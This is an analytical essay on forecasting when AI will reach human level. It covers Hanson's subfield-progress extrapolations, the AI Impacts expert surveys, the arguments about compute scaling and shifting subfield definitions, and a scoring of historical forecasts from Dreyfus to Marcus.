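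Progress may have sped up, so that a long career includes slow early years. Suppose a subfield advanced by half a percentage point a year for fifteen years and then by two points a year for five. Someone who started twenty years ago has seen it cover 17.5 percent of the distance, and at that average pace the rest would take 94 more years. Someone who started five years ago has seen it cover 10 of the 92.5 points that were then left, or 10.8 percent, and at that pace the rest would take 41 years. The two agree about how far the subfield advanced each year, and the newcomer's estimate is correct if the recent pace holds. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, which gives this explanation some support.

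But acceleration can explain only part of the gap unless progress was concentrated in very recent years. If a typical veteran had twenty years in the subfield and a typical newcomer five, and all the progress came in the last five years, both would report the same fraction and the veteran's wait would come out four times as long. The actual medians, counted from 2016, are 146 and 28 years, a ratio of 5.2. With the same twenty and five years, they correspond to answers of about 12 and 15 percent, which cannot both be right for the same subfield, because a longer stretch of its history cannot contain less progress. The typical years are guesses, and if veterans had 26 years, acceleration could just account for the whole gap, but only if nearly all the progress had come in the newcomer's five years.

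The veterans may also have worked in subfields that progressed more slowly. Few people in 2016 could have worked in deep learning for twenty years, because it became popular only after 2012. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may instead overrate what has happened since they arrived.

People may also have given a similar round number however long they had worked. If everyone answers 15 percent, a five-year respondent implies 28 more years and a twenty-year respondent implies 113, even if they agree about AI. If veterans were more sceptical, they should also give later dates when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found no significant effect of time in the field on direct forecasts in a 2023 survey, which fits the round-number explanation fairly well. The four experience groups had only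 36 to 65 people each, so the survey could have missed a modest effect, but its data show nothing like the sixfold gap between 24 and 142 years.

### Katja Grace's explanations

Before the 2016 survey, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had noticed a related discrepancy. Researchers who forecast human-level AI directly put it thirty or forty years away, while Hanson's experts said their subfields had covered 5 or 10 percent of the distance in twenty years. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) lists nine possible reasons for the difference, and the 2016 answers help distinguish among them.

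One explanation was that the two questions lead people to think differently. People who picture a project from the inside tend to underestimate how long it will take, and extrapolating from the past corrects for this. If that were the main reason, the same group should give earlier dates when asked directly than when asked about fractions. The 2016 respondents did not. Their median direct forecast was 40 years from 2016, or 36 from 2020, the same as the extrapolation. The exact match is partly luck, since direct questions with other wording gave less consistent answers. Still, it suggests that Hanson's results differed more because of the people he asked than because of his question.

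Grace had also suggested that his small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or people who are hard to impress. His sample did include analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no respondent named in the 2016 survey. The 2016 sample doesn't represent AI research as a whole either. It has the opposite weakness, because it contained only machine-learning researchers, at a time when their field was booming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

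Another suggestion was that Hanson inspires modesty or agreement in the people he talks to, since most of them gave figures at or near his own 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has tested this, and Cardie and Faltings were evidently willing to disagree with him.

Or the question may be too hard, because nobody has seen level C, the finish line. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on why human-level AI seems to recede, argues that progress enlarges people's estimate of the whole problem. If a researcher thinks that a subfield has covered 20 units out of 100 in 20 years, Hanson's formula gives 80 more years. If researchers then discover that the full distance is 200 units, the same progress amounts to 10 percent and the wait becomes 180 years. Estimates of this kind would be too optimistic wherever researchers have yet to discover the hard parts.

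### The computing power that a 372-year forecast assumes

Grace's list included a problem of scale. People might expect the fraction covered to grow exponentially and not think of that as acceleration. Mark Xu, writing up interviews with Carl Shulman, turned a similar thought into a stronger objection. A linear extrapolation assumes that the causes of past progress continue, and one of those causes was a huge growth in computing power. They worked out how much growth 372 more years would involve:

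1. The price of a computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years. There are about 48 such periods in 372 years, so a dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much.
2. The world economy grows by 3.5 percent a year. Over 372 years that multiplies it by about 10⁵, and the budget for the largest training run grows in step.
3. Together these give 10⁵³ times as much computing power.
4. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The largest run in 2392 would therefore use about 10⁷⁶.

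Applying the same rates to the shorter waits gives much smaller numbers, here rounded down to whole powers of ten.

| Wait from 2020 | Growth in computing power | Operations in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 372 years, Hanson's sample | 10⁵³ | 10⁷⁶ |
| 142 years, 2016 respondents with at least 20 years | 10²⁰ | 10⁴³ |
| 36 years, all 2016 respondents | 10⁵ | 10²⁸ |

Xu and Shulman considered the first figure absurd because it is vastly more than they think evolution used to produce human intelligence, and evolution had no engineer to guide it. They acknowledged that such growth would break physical limits long before 2392. The second figure is roughly on the scale they assign to evolution, and they found it more arguable but still extremely high. The objection is therefore much stronger against Hanson's sample than against the 2016 survey. Their growth rates were also cautious,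 since the rates left out the rising share of the economy that goes into AI.

They concluded that the experts' fractions must rise faster as inputs grow, with most of the apparent progress coming late. They compared this to savings, where one dollar at 10 percent interest takes about 242 years to become ten billion. It reaches one billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years, and the other nine-tenths take another 24. A saver who multiplied 217 by ten would expect to wait about 2,170 years, nine times the actual wait. Measuring progress by the number of tenfold increases would have given the right answer, since one billion is nine of the ten steps.

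The example from evolution also shows how an honest expert could report very little progress until shortly before AI reaches human level. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's history, and the human brain is less than ten times the size of theirs. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90 percent of the way to a human's.

That is a good reason to distrust 372 years, but it does not give another date. The savings example assumes that ability grows in proportion to computing power. If each tenfold increase in computing power instead added the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computing power would produce steady progress, and Hanson's straight line would be correct for as long as that growth lasted. That growth could not last 372 years, so the true wait would then be longer. Xu and Shulman reject this because of what evolution achieved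 with far less computing power.

### Whether ideas or computers set the pace

A defender of the long forecast can reply that computing power was never the limit, since someone who does not know what program to run gains little from a faster machine. On this view, 5 percent in twenty years measures how quickly researchers find the necessary ideas, and 10⁵³ is just the amount of computation that computers would do in the meantime. The argument from evolution is also much weaker, because engineers could know how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence without knowing how to repeat the process.

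Hanson would have difficulty using this reply. He has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on the computers of the day, and that better hardware lets researchers try more of them. Progress in algorithms would then depend largely on progress in hardware.

Hanson has also measured the remaining distance in economic growth rather than years. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries amount to twenty doublings. He imagined that emulations, computer copies of human brains, might arrive halfway through and make the economy double every month, so that the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. Xu and Shulman took such passages to mean that he expects human-level AI to need enormous growth in inputs. At the least, his forecast of "two to four centuries" assumed that economic growth would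 not speed up.

Researchers do not credit either factor alone for the progress in AI. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents imagined a past with less of each input and estimated how much of that progress would have been lost.

| Change to the past | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
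| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as many researchers | 25% |

The losses add up to far more than 100 percent, which is reasonable if the inputs depend on each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the 2025 paper, reports that cheaper computing again came out as the most important input in the 2023 survey. It also reports suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which suggested that some people had misunderstood the question. The results slightly favour computing power, but they cannot settle the dispute because they are opinions about a hypothetical past.

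### The question in later surveys

The 2023 survey still included a question about fractional progress, though the early version of the paper reported only whether progress had sped up. In the journal version, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues describe the calculation as years in the area divided by the fraction covered. As printed, that formula omits Hanson's final step of subtracting the years already spent. Someone who had worked in an area for five years and answered 25 percent would get 20 years instead of 15. If they calculated it that way, the true median is shorter than 19 years, perhaps by about five years, since the median respondent had spent five years in the area.

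The change in answers since 2016 provides a rough test of the straight-line extrapolation. The 2016 answers implied 40 more years, so at a constant pace the 2023 answers should have implied 33, but they implied 19 or fewer. Acceleration would produce this gap, and 60 percent of the 2023 respondents did report that progress was faster in the second half of their time in the area, compared with 17 percent who said it was faster in the first half. However, the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, and it took place less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, which might have made recent progress seem larger, even to careful researchers.

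The fraction question has always attracted less attention than direct forecasts of a date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, leads with date forecasts from the 2024 round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also asks its panel about dates and scenarios.

Grace and colleagues included the fraction question as a third source of evidence, but they pointed out a weakness that surveying more people would not fix. Some of the areas people name are tasks, such as speech recognition, and others are methods, such as reinforcement learning. AI may need to master most of the tasks, but it does not need most of the methods. If a few methods automate everything, the rest could stay far from human level forever. A specialist in genetic algorithms might have reported in 2016 that the method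 had covered 1 percent of the distance in twenty years. Even if that was accurate, the formula would have given another 1,980 years to reach human-level performance, which a different method might reach much sooner.

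## Whether old subfield definitions are a fair basis for judging progress

That specialist in genetic algorithms would have followed Hanson's instructions exactly. Hanson wants people to judge a field "as it was conceived twenty years ago" to avoid selection bias, since anyone looking back can draw a boundary around the work that went well and call it a field.

Suppose researchers in 1992 were working on ten equally important problems. By 2012, they have solved one and gone 5 percent of the way toward solving each of the other nine, so average progress is 14.5 percent. But the solved problem is now a subfield with its own name, conference and specialists. If Hanson asked only those specialists how far their subfield had come, they would answer 100 percent, and AI would look almost finished.

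Hanson did not state the rule in print until October 2013, after Mitchell, Shanahan and others had answered, so some early respondents may have had a newer definition in mind. The 2016 survey had no such rule. Respondents named their own area, and the replies that AI Impacts lists include "machine learning", "deep learning" and "deep neural networks". The difference in definitions may explain part of the gap that remained between the two surveys when AI Impacts compared only their most experienced respondents.

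A fixed list of subfields, defined as they were in a past year, has the opposite bias. It retains approaches that rivals have since overtaken, and it may omit the one that succeeded. It also depends on the judgement of people who stayed in their subfields. Someone who left expert systems for neural networks in 2005 could not have answered Hanson properly about either in 2015, because they had stopped following the first and had spent only ten years in the second. How this affects the answers is unclear, since people who stay may be unusually loyal to a method or unusually tired of it. Veterans' answers in the 2016 survey implied longer waits, but they don't resolve this uncertainty because the survey had no questions about areas that people had left.

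Finished subfields can also be left out of the data. AI Impacts excluded the four answers of 100 percent or more because it wanted to know about the progress still to come. But if human-level AI arrives when half the subfields are done, a finished subfield should count as a wait of zero. Adding the four answers back would move the median only two places down a ranking of 107 people, so leaving them out made little difference in 2016. It would matter more in a survey taken after many subfields were finished.

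### How the boundaries of AI moved

A list of AI's subfields also depends on what people count as AI, and neural networks have been included, excluded and then included again. According to Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, the funding proposal for the 1950s summer school that launched the name "artificial intelligence" listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest. By the 1980s, AI textbooks had dropped them. Patrick Winston's book, the most widely adopted of the early ones, never mentioned them, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the two areas that people now associate most closely with neural networks.

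A small group drew that boundary. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the seven AI textbooks he found from 1971 to 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. Three had written their doctorates under Minsky, whose book had done much to discredit perceptrons. Meanwhile, work on neural networks continued under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning", often in engineering schools. The neural network specialists at Manchester had trained in electrical engineering and physics.

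The same problem arises within a single task, speech recognition. In the 1970s ARPA classed its speech programme as artificial intelligence, but IBM did not class Jelinek's statistical work that way. A forecaster who asked AI laboratories about speech in 1980 would have heard about programs built on knowledge of language and could easily have missed the statistical approach, which led to working products.

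Hanson's rule is therefore ambiguous. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks wrote that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasised the role of knowledge. Computational linguists often illustrated the point with "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The argument was that a program can tell which "flies" is the verb only if it knows that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Statistical methods made great progress on handling such sentences, but almost none on giving machines the knowledge to understand them. How much progress the rule credits them with depends on which of these aims defined the field as conceived in 1977.

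### Lists from 1991, 1994 and 2027

The call for papers for the 1991 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) divides the field into 15 areas. It lists neither neural networks nor genetic algorithms, even among the seven subtopics of machine learning. The organisers had just revised the list, renaming some areas and eliminating others, partly to spread papers more evenly. A forecaster who adopted the list a year earlier would therefore have used a different set of areas.

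Three years later, the *AAAI-94 Call for Papers* (Skalsky, 1993) included both methods in a single alphabetical list of 46 subjects, with genetic algorithms between game playing and geometric reasoning. The organisers wanted to attract a broader range of researchers and invited papers from under-represented areas. They may have added the two methods for that reason, rather than because of any sudden advance between 1991 and 1994.

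For its conference in February 2027, AAAI offers 17 areas and more than 200 topics. The table follows some subjects through the three lists.

| Subject | Defined by | 1991 | 1994 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Task | "Speech recognition", under perception | "Speech understanding" | An area shared with audio |
| Machine translation | Task | Only the wider area of natural language | Listed | A topic under language |
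| Grasping | Task | "Grasp planning", under robotics | Only "robotics" | "Manipulation", under robotics |
| Expert systems | Method | Under knowledge-based systems | Listed | Not named |
| Case-based reasoning | Method | Under knowledge-based systems | Listed | Not named |
| Genetic algorithms | Method | Not named | Listed | Two topics on evolutionary methods |
| Neural networks | Method | Not named | Listed | "Deep learning", in two topics |

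The names of tasks have lasted much better than the names of methods. Neither "neural networks" nor "expert systems" appears in the 2027 list, even though neural networks were the winning method. Someone who checked which labels from 1994 had survived would conclude that both approaches had died out.

Another list from the same period did include neural networks. In 1991 the Association for Computing Machinery drew up a classification of all computing research, which stayed valid through 1997 according to ACM (1991). In the copy from ACM (1995), "Connectionism and neural nets" is one of seven entries under learning and one of 61 under artificial intelligence. Neural networks also appear under processor design, the theory of computation and pattern recognition, while genetic algorithms have no entry. A forecaster using a fixed list from 1991 could therefore have found neural networks present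 or missing, depending on the document. A simple average over all 61 artificial intelligence entries would have given them a weight of less than 2 percent.

The ACM list also has an entry for "Language models", an old term that has changed meaning and now mostly refers to very large neural networks trained on text.

None of these lists was designed to measure progress. AAAI used its topics in 1991 to help choose reviewers, and still does. It now advises authors to pick their main topic by method, and by application only if the results are much more impressive than the technique. Under that advice, a general learning method that happens to improve translation belongs under machine learning, and a forecaster who looked only at papers filed under translation would miss it.

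### A worked example with five subfields

Suppose a forecaster in 1992 lists five subfields, each defined by a method. By 2026 the subfields have covered 5, 5, 5, 15 and 70 percent of the distance to human-level performance on their tasks. These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles what happens when one approach advances much faster than the others. For a subfield that has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, Hanson's formula, with 34 years in place of his 20, gives 34/*f* − 34 years remaining.

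- The median subfield has covered 5 percent, so 34/0.05 − 34 = 646 years remain.
- The mean is 20 percent, which leaves 34/0.20 − 34 = 136 years.
- The leader has covered 70 percent, which leaves 34/0.70 − 34, or about 15 years.

The same five answers therefore put human-level AI in 2672, 2162 or 2041. The mean itself is ambiguous, because averaging the five waits instead of the five fractions gives 429 years.

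The result also depends on which subfields are on the list. It could be different if the forecaster's list had left out the leading subfield, as AAAI's list for 1991 left out neural networks, or if that subfield had become so popular that by 2026 it counted as five subfields, each at 70 percent.

| Rule | Original list | Leader left off | Leader counted as five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 646 years | 646 years | 15 years |
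| Mean fraction | 136 years | 419 years | 47 years |
| Leader | 15 years | 193 years | 15 years |

Leaving out the only approach that succeeded does not change the median wait. Splitting that approach into five reduces the median from 646 years to 15, although no machine has become more capable. This is the selection bias Hanson wanted to avoid, and it can be very large.

The leading method's figure depends on the assumption that its pace will continue. The forecaster knows which method leads only in hindsight, and a method that came first of five has probably had some luck as well as merit. Hao's list of approaches that each led for a decade or so and then lost their place is a reason for caution. The example also treats "human level" as if it meant the same for every method, which is doubtful because a method can reach human level only at the tasks people use it for.

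### Whether AI needs every subfield or one general method

The leader's 15 years would be the right forecast if one general method were enough. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, held a version of this view in its notes of a conversation with Hanson, seeing some possibility that a few more advances about as significant as deep learning would let researchers solve most or all of the remaining problems. In Hanson's summary, the argument is that the human brain relies on relatively few algorithms or large-scale design features. If so, machines might also need only a few, and the slow progress of a hundred other methods would not help predict when researchers will find them.

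AAAI's current list gives this view some support. Seven of its 17 areas have topics that mention language models or foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. These areas include vision, speech, robotics and planning as well as language. But wide use is weak evidence that a method will provide a general solution. In ACM's 1991 classification, the single heading "Applications and Expert Systems" covers games, law, medicine, cartography and office work, and expert systems did not become a general solution in any of them.

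Hanson expects broadly capable AI to need human-level ability in most subfields. The best argument for this is that useful work combines abilities, and the weakest one limits the result. Suppose a household robot understands 95 percent of requests, plans correctly 95 percent of the time, and manages to pick up and hold the right object 20 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, it completes about 18 percent of its jobs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20). Perfect understanding would raise that only to 19 percent. On this view, a forecaster should look at whichever necessary ability is improving most slowly, because rapid progress in the others matters little.

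The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about methods and the second about tasks, the distinction that Grace and colleagues drew. One working method per task is enough, so a forecaster can take the shortest wait among the methods for each task, and then the longest of those waits across the tasks. Here is an invented example, in years:

| Task | Hand-written rules | Evolution | Neural networks | Shortest wait |
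|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 600 | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Grasping | 300 | 500 | 60 | 60 |

The answer is 60 years, the time until grasping is solved. The median of all six figures is 400 years, mostly because it includes methods that nobody would need. The figure for the leading method alone is 10 years, but it leaves out grasping.

When the figures are combined this way, leaving out a method can only make the estimate too long, since a new method could shorten the shortest wait but never lengthen it. Leaving out a necessary task can only make the estimate too short. AI Impacts raises both possibilities when it warns that a few subfields might reach human level early and be enough, and that some important subfields may not exist yet. A forecaster in 1992 was bound to miss some methods and may well have missed some tasks too.

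### Three of Hanson's areas in 2026

The answers Hanson collected imply a forecast for 2026 if each subfield kept its pace. For example, Cardie's 20 percent in 20 years is one percentage point a year, so another 13 years would bring language to 33 percent.

| Area | Answer | Same pace continued to 2026 | Position on the old task in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% | Far above the line |
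| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% | Far above the line |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% | Above the line, but disputed |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | Probably above the line, by an uncertain amount |

The last column is a judgement, since Hanson added his final answer in 2017 and these specialists have not given him new figures. The judgement is firmest for language. In 1991, ACM listed discourse, language generation, language models, parsing and understanding, machine translation, speech, and text analysis under natural language processing. Programs in ordinary use now do practical work in all of these areas. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but that deeper question answering still needed much more progress. Language models have since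 made most of their visible progress in deeper question answering. Even the fairly small mathematics models that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned solved about 80 percent of a set of competition problems.

A high score for language in 2026 also raises doubts about the earlier scores. If language was at 10 percent in 2016, as Kautz put it, and is at 80 percent now, it advanced 14 times as fast in the last ten years as in the previous twenty. That is possible, and Kautz did report acceleration. But researchers may have been much further along by 2016 than anyone could see, because the techniques existed and only the large models were missing.

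Sceptics about progress in language accept that the programs are useful, but object that a model can give a fluent answer that is false, and that a test score means less if similar questions were in the training text. "Human level" is also vague, since a model may translate better than most people but worse than a good professional. These objections could reasonably lower a score of 90 percent to 60, but it is much harder to see how they could lower it to 15.

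The dispute over analogical reasoning is deeper because people disagree about what the ability is. In the years before 1992, Mitchell worked on Copycat, a program that solved letter puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people answer *ijl*, replacing the last letter with its successor. Current language models can usually do this too, but they may be recalling a pattern from their training text, since such puzzles have been in print for decades. One check is to invent an alphabet in which, say, *m* follows *k*, so that the right answer becomes *ijm*. A model that still answers *ijl* has probably not applied the rule. A defender can reply that the model understood the analogy but lost track of the order of an unfamiliar alphabet, as people sometimes do.

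The same question arises with Qiu and colleagues' results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Their model improved greatly with fine-tuning, but people disagree about whether the gain was in analogical reasoning or in familiarity with this kind of puzzle. The model was also fairly small, so its score is only a lower bound on what AI could do in 2026. A commenter on Hanson's post judged two earlier neural network techniques to be an advance on analogy, but of less than 15 percent. One of them represents words as lists of numbers, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". This solves a kind of analogy by arithmetic, and a researcher who thinks analogy requires noticing a relationship would give it very little credit.

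Robotic grasping is the hardest of the three to score. Results depend on the gripper, the objects and their arrangement, so success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. Warehouse robots pick up many kinds of goods, often with suction cups. That is considerable progress if Dollar's subfield was about moving objects, but very little if it was about matching the human hand. Robot arms controlled by neural networks have also done delicate jobs in demonstrations, such as folding clothes. But a demonstration may show the best of many attempts, and a high score would require evidence that a robot handles unfamiliar objects about as reliably as a person does.

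An old test with recorded results would be a better guide to progress than memory. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at his 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 2,247 pairs of a video and a sentence. They considered the sentence true in 601 cases (26.7 percent) and thought it described an important event in 178 (7.9 percent). Running a current model on the same videos, with the same instructions to judges, would show how much performance on this task has changed. Neither this comparison nor a list of subfields can show how much of human vision and language the task covers.

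### Which definitions suit which forecast

The 1992 definition of a research programme, including its methods, is the right one for judging how good an investment the programme was. The stalled approaches belong in that calculation because people spent money and careers on them. Hanson's rule suits this question well, provided that someone also finds the researchers who left the field.

A forecast of what machines will be able to do should keep the tasks as researchers defined them in the past but let the methods change. Keeping the tasks fixed prevents forecasters from counting only the successes. If the methods are fixed too, the forecast includes time spent waiting for progress in approaches that nobody will use. A forecast of human-level AI must also add necessary tasks that the old list missed and consider how many of the listed tasks are necessary. The answers Hanson collected about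 language and grasping are therefore more useful than a specialist's answer about genetic algorithms would have been, although Cardie and Kautz both seem to have scored progress in language far too low to predict what machines can do in 2026.

Current method labels are useful for choosing what to study or fund next, since a student cannot join a subfield that no longer exists. But they are a poor basis for measuring past progress, because successful methods produce new subfields and unsuccessful ones disappear.

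## Past and present forecasts that an approach would succeed or fail

A forecaster who predicts when AI will manage certain tasks, by whatever method, still has to judge whether the leading method will ever manage them. People have made such judgements since the 1950s, and enough of the forecasts have come due that we can score them. Optimists about symbolic AI in the 1960s were badly wrong, and sceptics about neural networks in 2022 were wrong about a good deal.

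### Dreyfus and the first step

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that success on easy cases does not show that a method leads to the goal. If it did, he said, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

Many programs of the time worked by searching through alternatives, and success at a first step can mislead because the number of alternatives grows so quickly. A program that considers ten options at each step has to examine 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead, but a trillion to look twelve steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling the mistake the "first-step fallacy" and explaining that the next step usually failed because of this explosion of combinations.

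Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, read Dreyfus's report half a century later. He found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often said a digital computer could not do something when he meant that a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time could not. The report holds up well as an assessment of those methods, but it would have been a poor forecast of what computers in general could do.

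A forecaster cannot use Dreyfus's argument to tell which first steps will lead to further progress. In 1996 it applied just as well to the neural networks that read bank cheques, yet recognising digits turned out to be a real step towards recognising photographs. Success on easy cases is weak evidence that an approach will work on harder ones, because approaches that later fail often succeed on easy cases too. A forecaster learns more by checking how fast the resources needed grow as the cases get harder.

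### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that most of the hype about human-level AI came from one period, 1956 to 1973, although people often say that AI researchers have promised it repeatedly. This table gives some forecasts from his study whose target dates have passed.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | It took 40 |
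| I. J. Good, 1962: an explosion of machine intelligence in about 1978 | Wrong |
| Claude Shannon, 1963: little that is spectacular from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two | Right |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI substantially solved within a generation | Wrong |
| Good, 1970: an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take 10 years | Wrong |
| 67 computer scientists, 1972: 59 percent expect adult human level within 50 years | Wrong, on most definitions |

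Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the most useful of these forecasts because he compared approaches. He expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which relies on rules of thumb. He thought research on nerve networks was important but had a long way to go, partly because simulations had at most a few thousand neurons and nobody knew how to connect billions. Backpropagation became widely known 23 years after this forecast. In 1961 Shannon had also suggested that recognising patterns might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple function. He gave no date for it, but this is a fair description of a trained neural network.

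Some famous examples of hype are weaker than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained careless errors. It misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment.

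The expert-system boom of the 1980s was mostly about profitable narrow programs. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues against overselling. A collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI includes only three made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power. Three groups made 46 of the 65: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

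Forecasters can generalise very little from this record, because one generation of researchers was far too optimistic about one family of methods, and most of the researchers who followed avoided giving dates. This is a good reason to discount the confidence of people who have just had their first successes, but not to correct every later forecast by the same amount.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

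In 2008 Hanson began debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute then hoped to build an AI that could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that a single such system might far surpass the rest of the world within weeks or hours, while Hanson expected the whole economy to improve together. They also disagreed about how AI would develop in the meantime. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison, scores their predictions by whether events would have surprised a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson more.

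| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built store of facts, a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | Emulations, slightly more likely | AI | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson, but disputed |
| Do improvements to one project help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
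| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less, with the right design | Unclear |

Hanson comes out slightly ahead overall in the comparison. He did best on computing power. He had said that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets researchers apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the return of neural networks very well. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, and anyone who believed him would have been very surprised by the spending on computation after 2012.

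But the approach Hanson picked was Cyc. He was impressed by the size and scope of its knowledge base. Yudkowsky proposed a test that did not depend on size: replace every English word in the program with a meaningless string and see what it can still do. A chess program would play as before. Cyc would still have its links between strings, but Yudkowsky thought it would contain no knowledge of the world except, perhaps, a little arithmetic. He was right about Cyc, and the test was easy to apply in 2008.

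Some readers of the comparison scored the predictions differently. One objected that two language models have no good way to exchange what they know. Another thought that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything. This reader gave Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting very general designs and Hanson a clear win for expecting huge investments. Even on the more generous scoring, none of these predictions named the approach that would win, which was neural networks trained on text. Either man could have been right about every general question in the table without knowing this.

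### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Researchers at OpenAI had found "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's error falls predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. Marcus replied that these laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding. He thought scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, and cited tests in which larger models improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

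Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural network entries by about three to one.

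The article was wrong as a forecast that reasoning would soon stop improving. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, and both handled everyday questions like the grape-juice one much better than GPT-3. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems with proofs written in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had needed a hybrid system that worked in a formal, computer-checkable language to reach silver.

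Marcus's forecasts about reliability did better. Language models still state falsehoods fluently, which was his main complaint about GPT-3. His case for hybrids, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods, is harder to judge. Developers now routinely let a model write a program and run it, and AlphaEvolve depends on an evaluator made of ordinary code. He can fairly call these systems hybrids, but the network writes the symbols in them, whereas he expected symbols to supply the reasoning that networks lacked.

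Marcus opened his Nautilus article with a failed forecast by a supporter of deep learning. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Six years later, by Marcus's account, not one radiologist had lost their job to it. Hinton had looked at how well networks read images, which is only part of a radiologist's work. MYCIN's developers had met the same difficulty with diagnosis in the 1970s.

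Many others, like Marcus, underestimated what was about to happen. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), scored the AI Impacts surveys on 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay. The 2016 respondents did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median forecast and six later. The 2022 respondents did very badly. Nine milestones arrived early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90 percent confidence interval. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The respondents also gave future dates for some things that AI had already done.

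Alexander suspects that people answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. If everyone says "about six years", a milestone that arrives in 2023 makes the 2016 group look much more accurate than the 2022 group. The answers partly support him. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had kept to the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same wait.

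### The present dispute over language models

Several prominent researchers still expect language models to fall short of human-level intelligence. They disagree with each other about what is missing.

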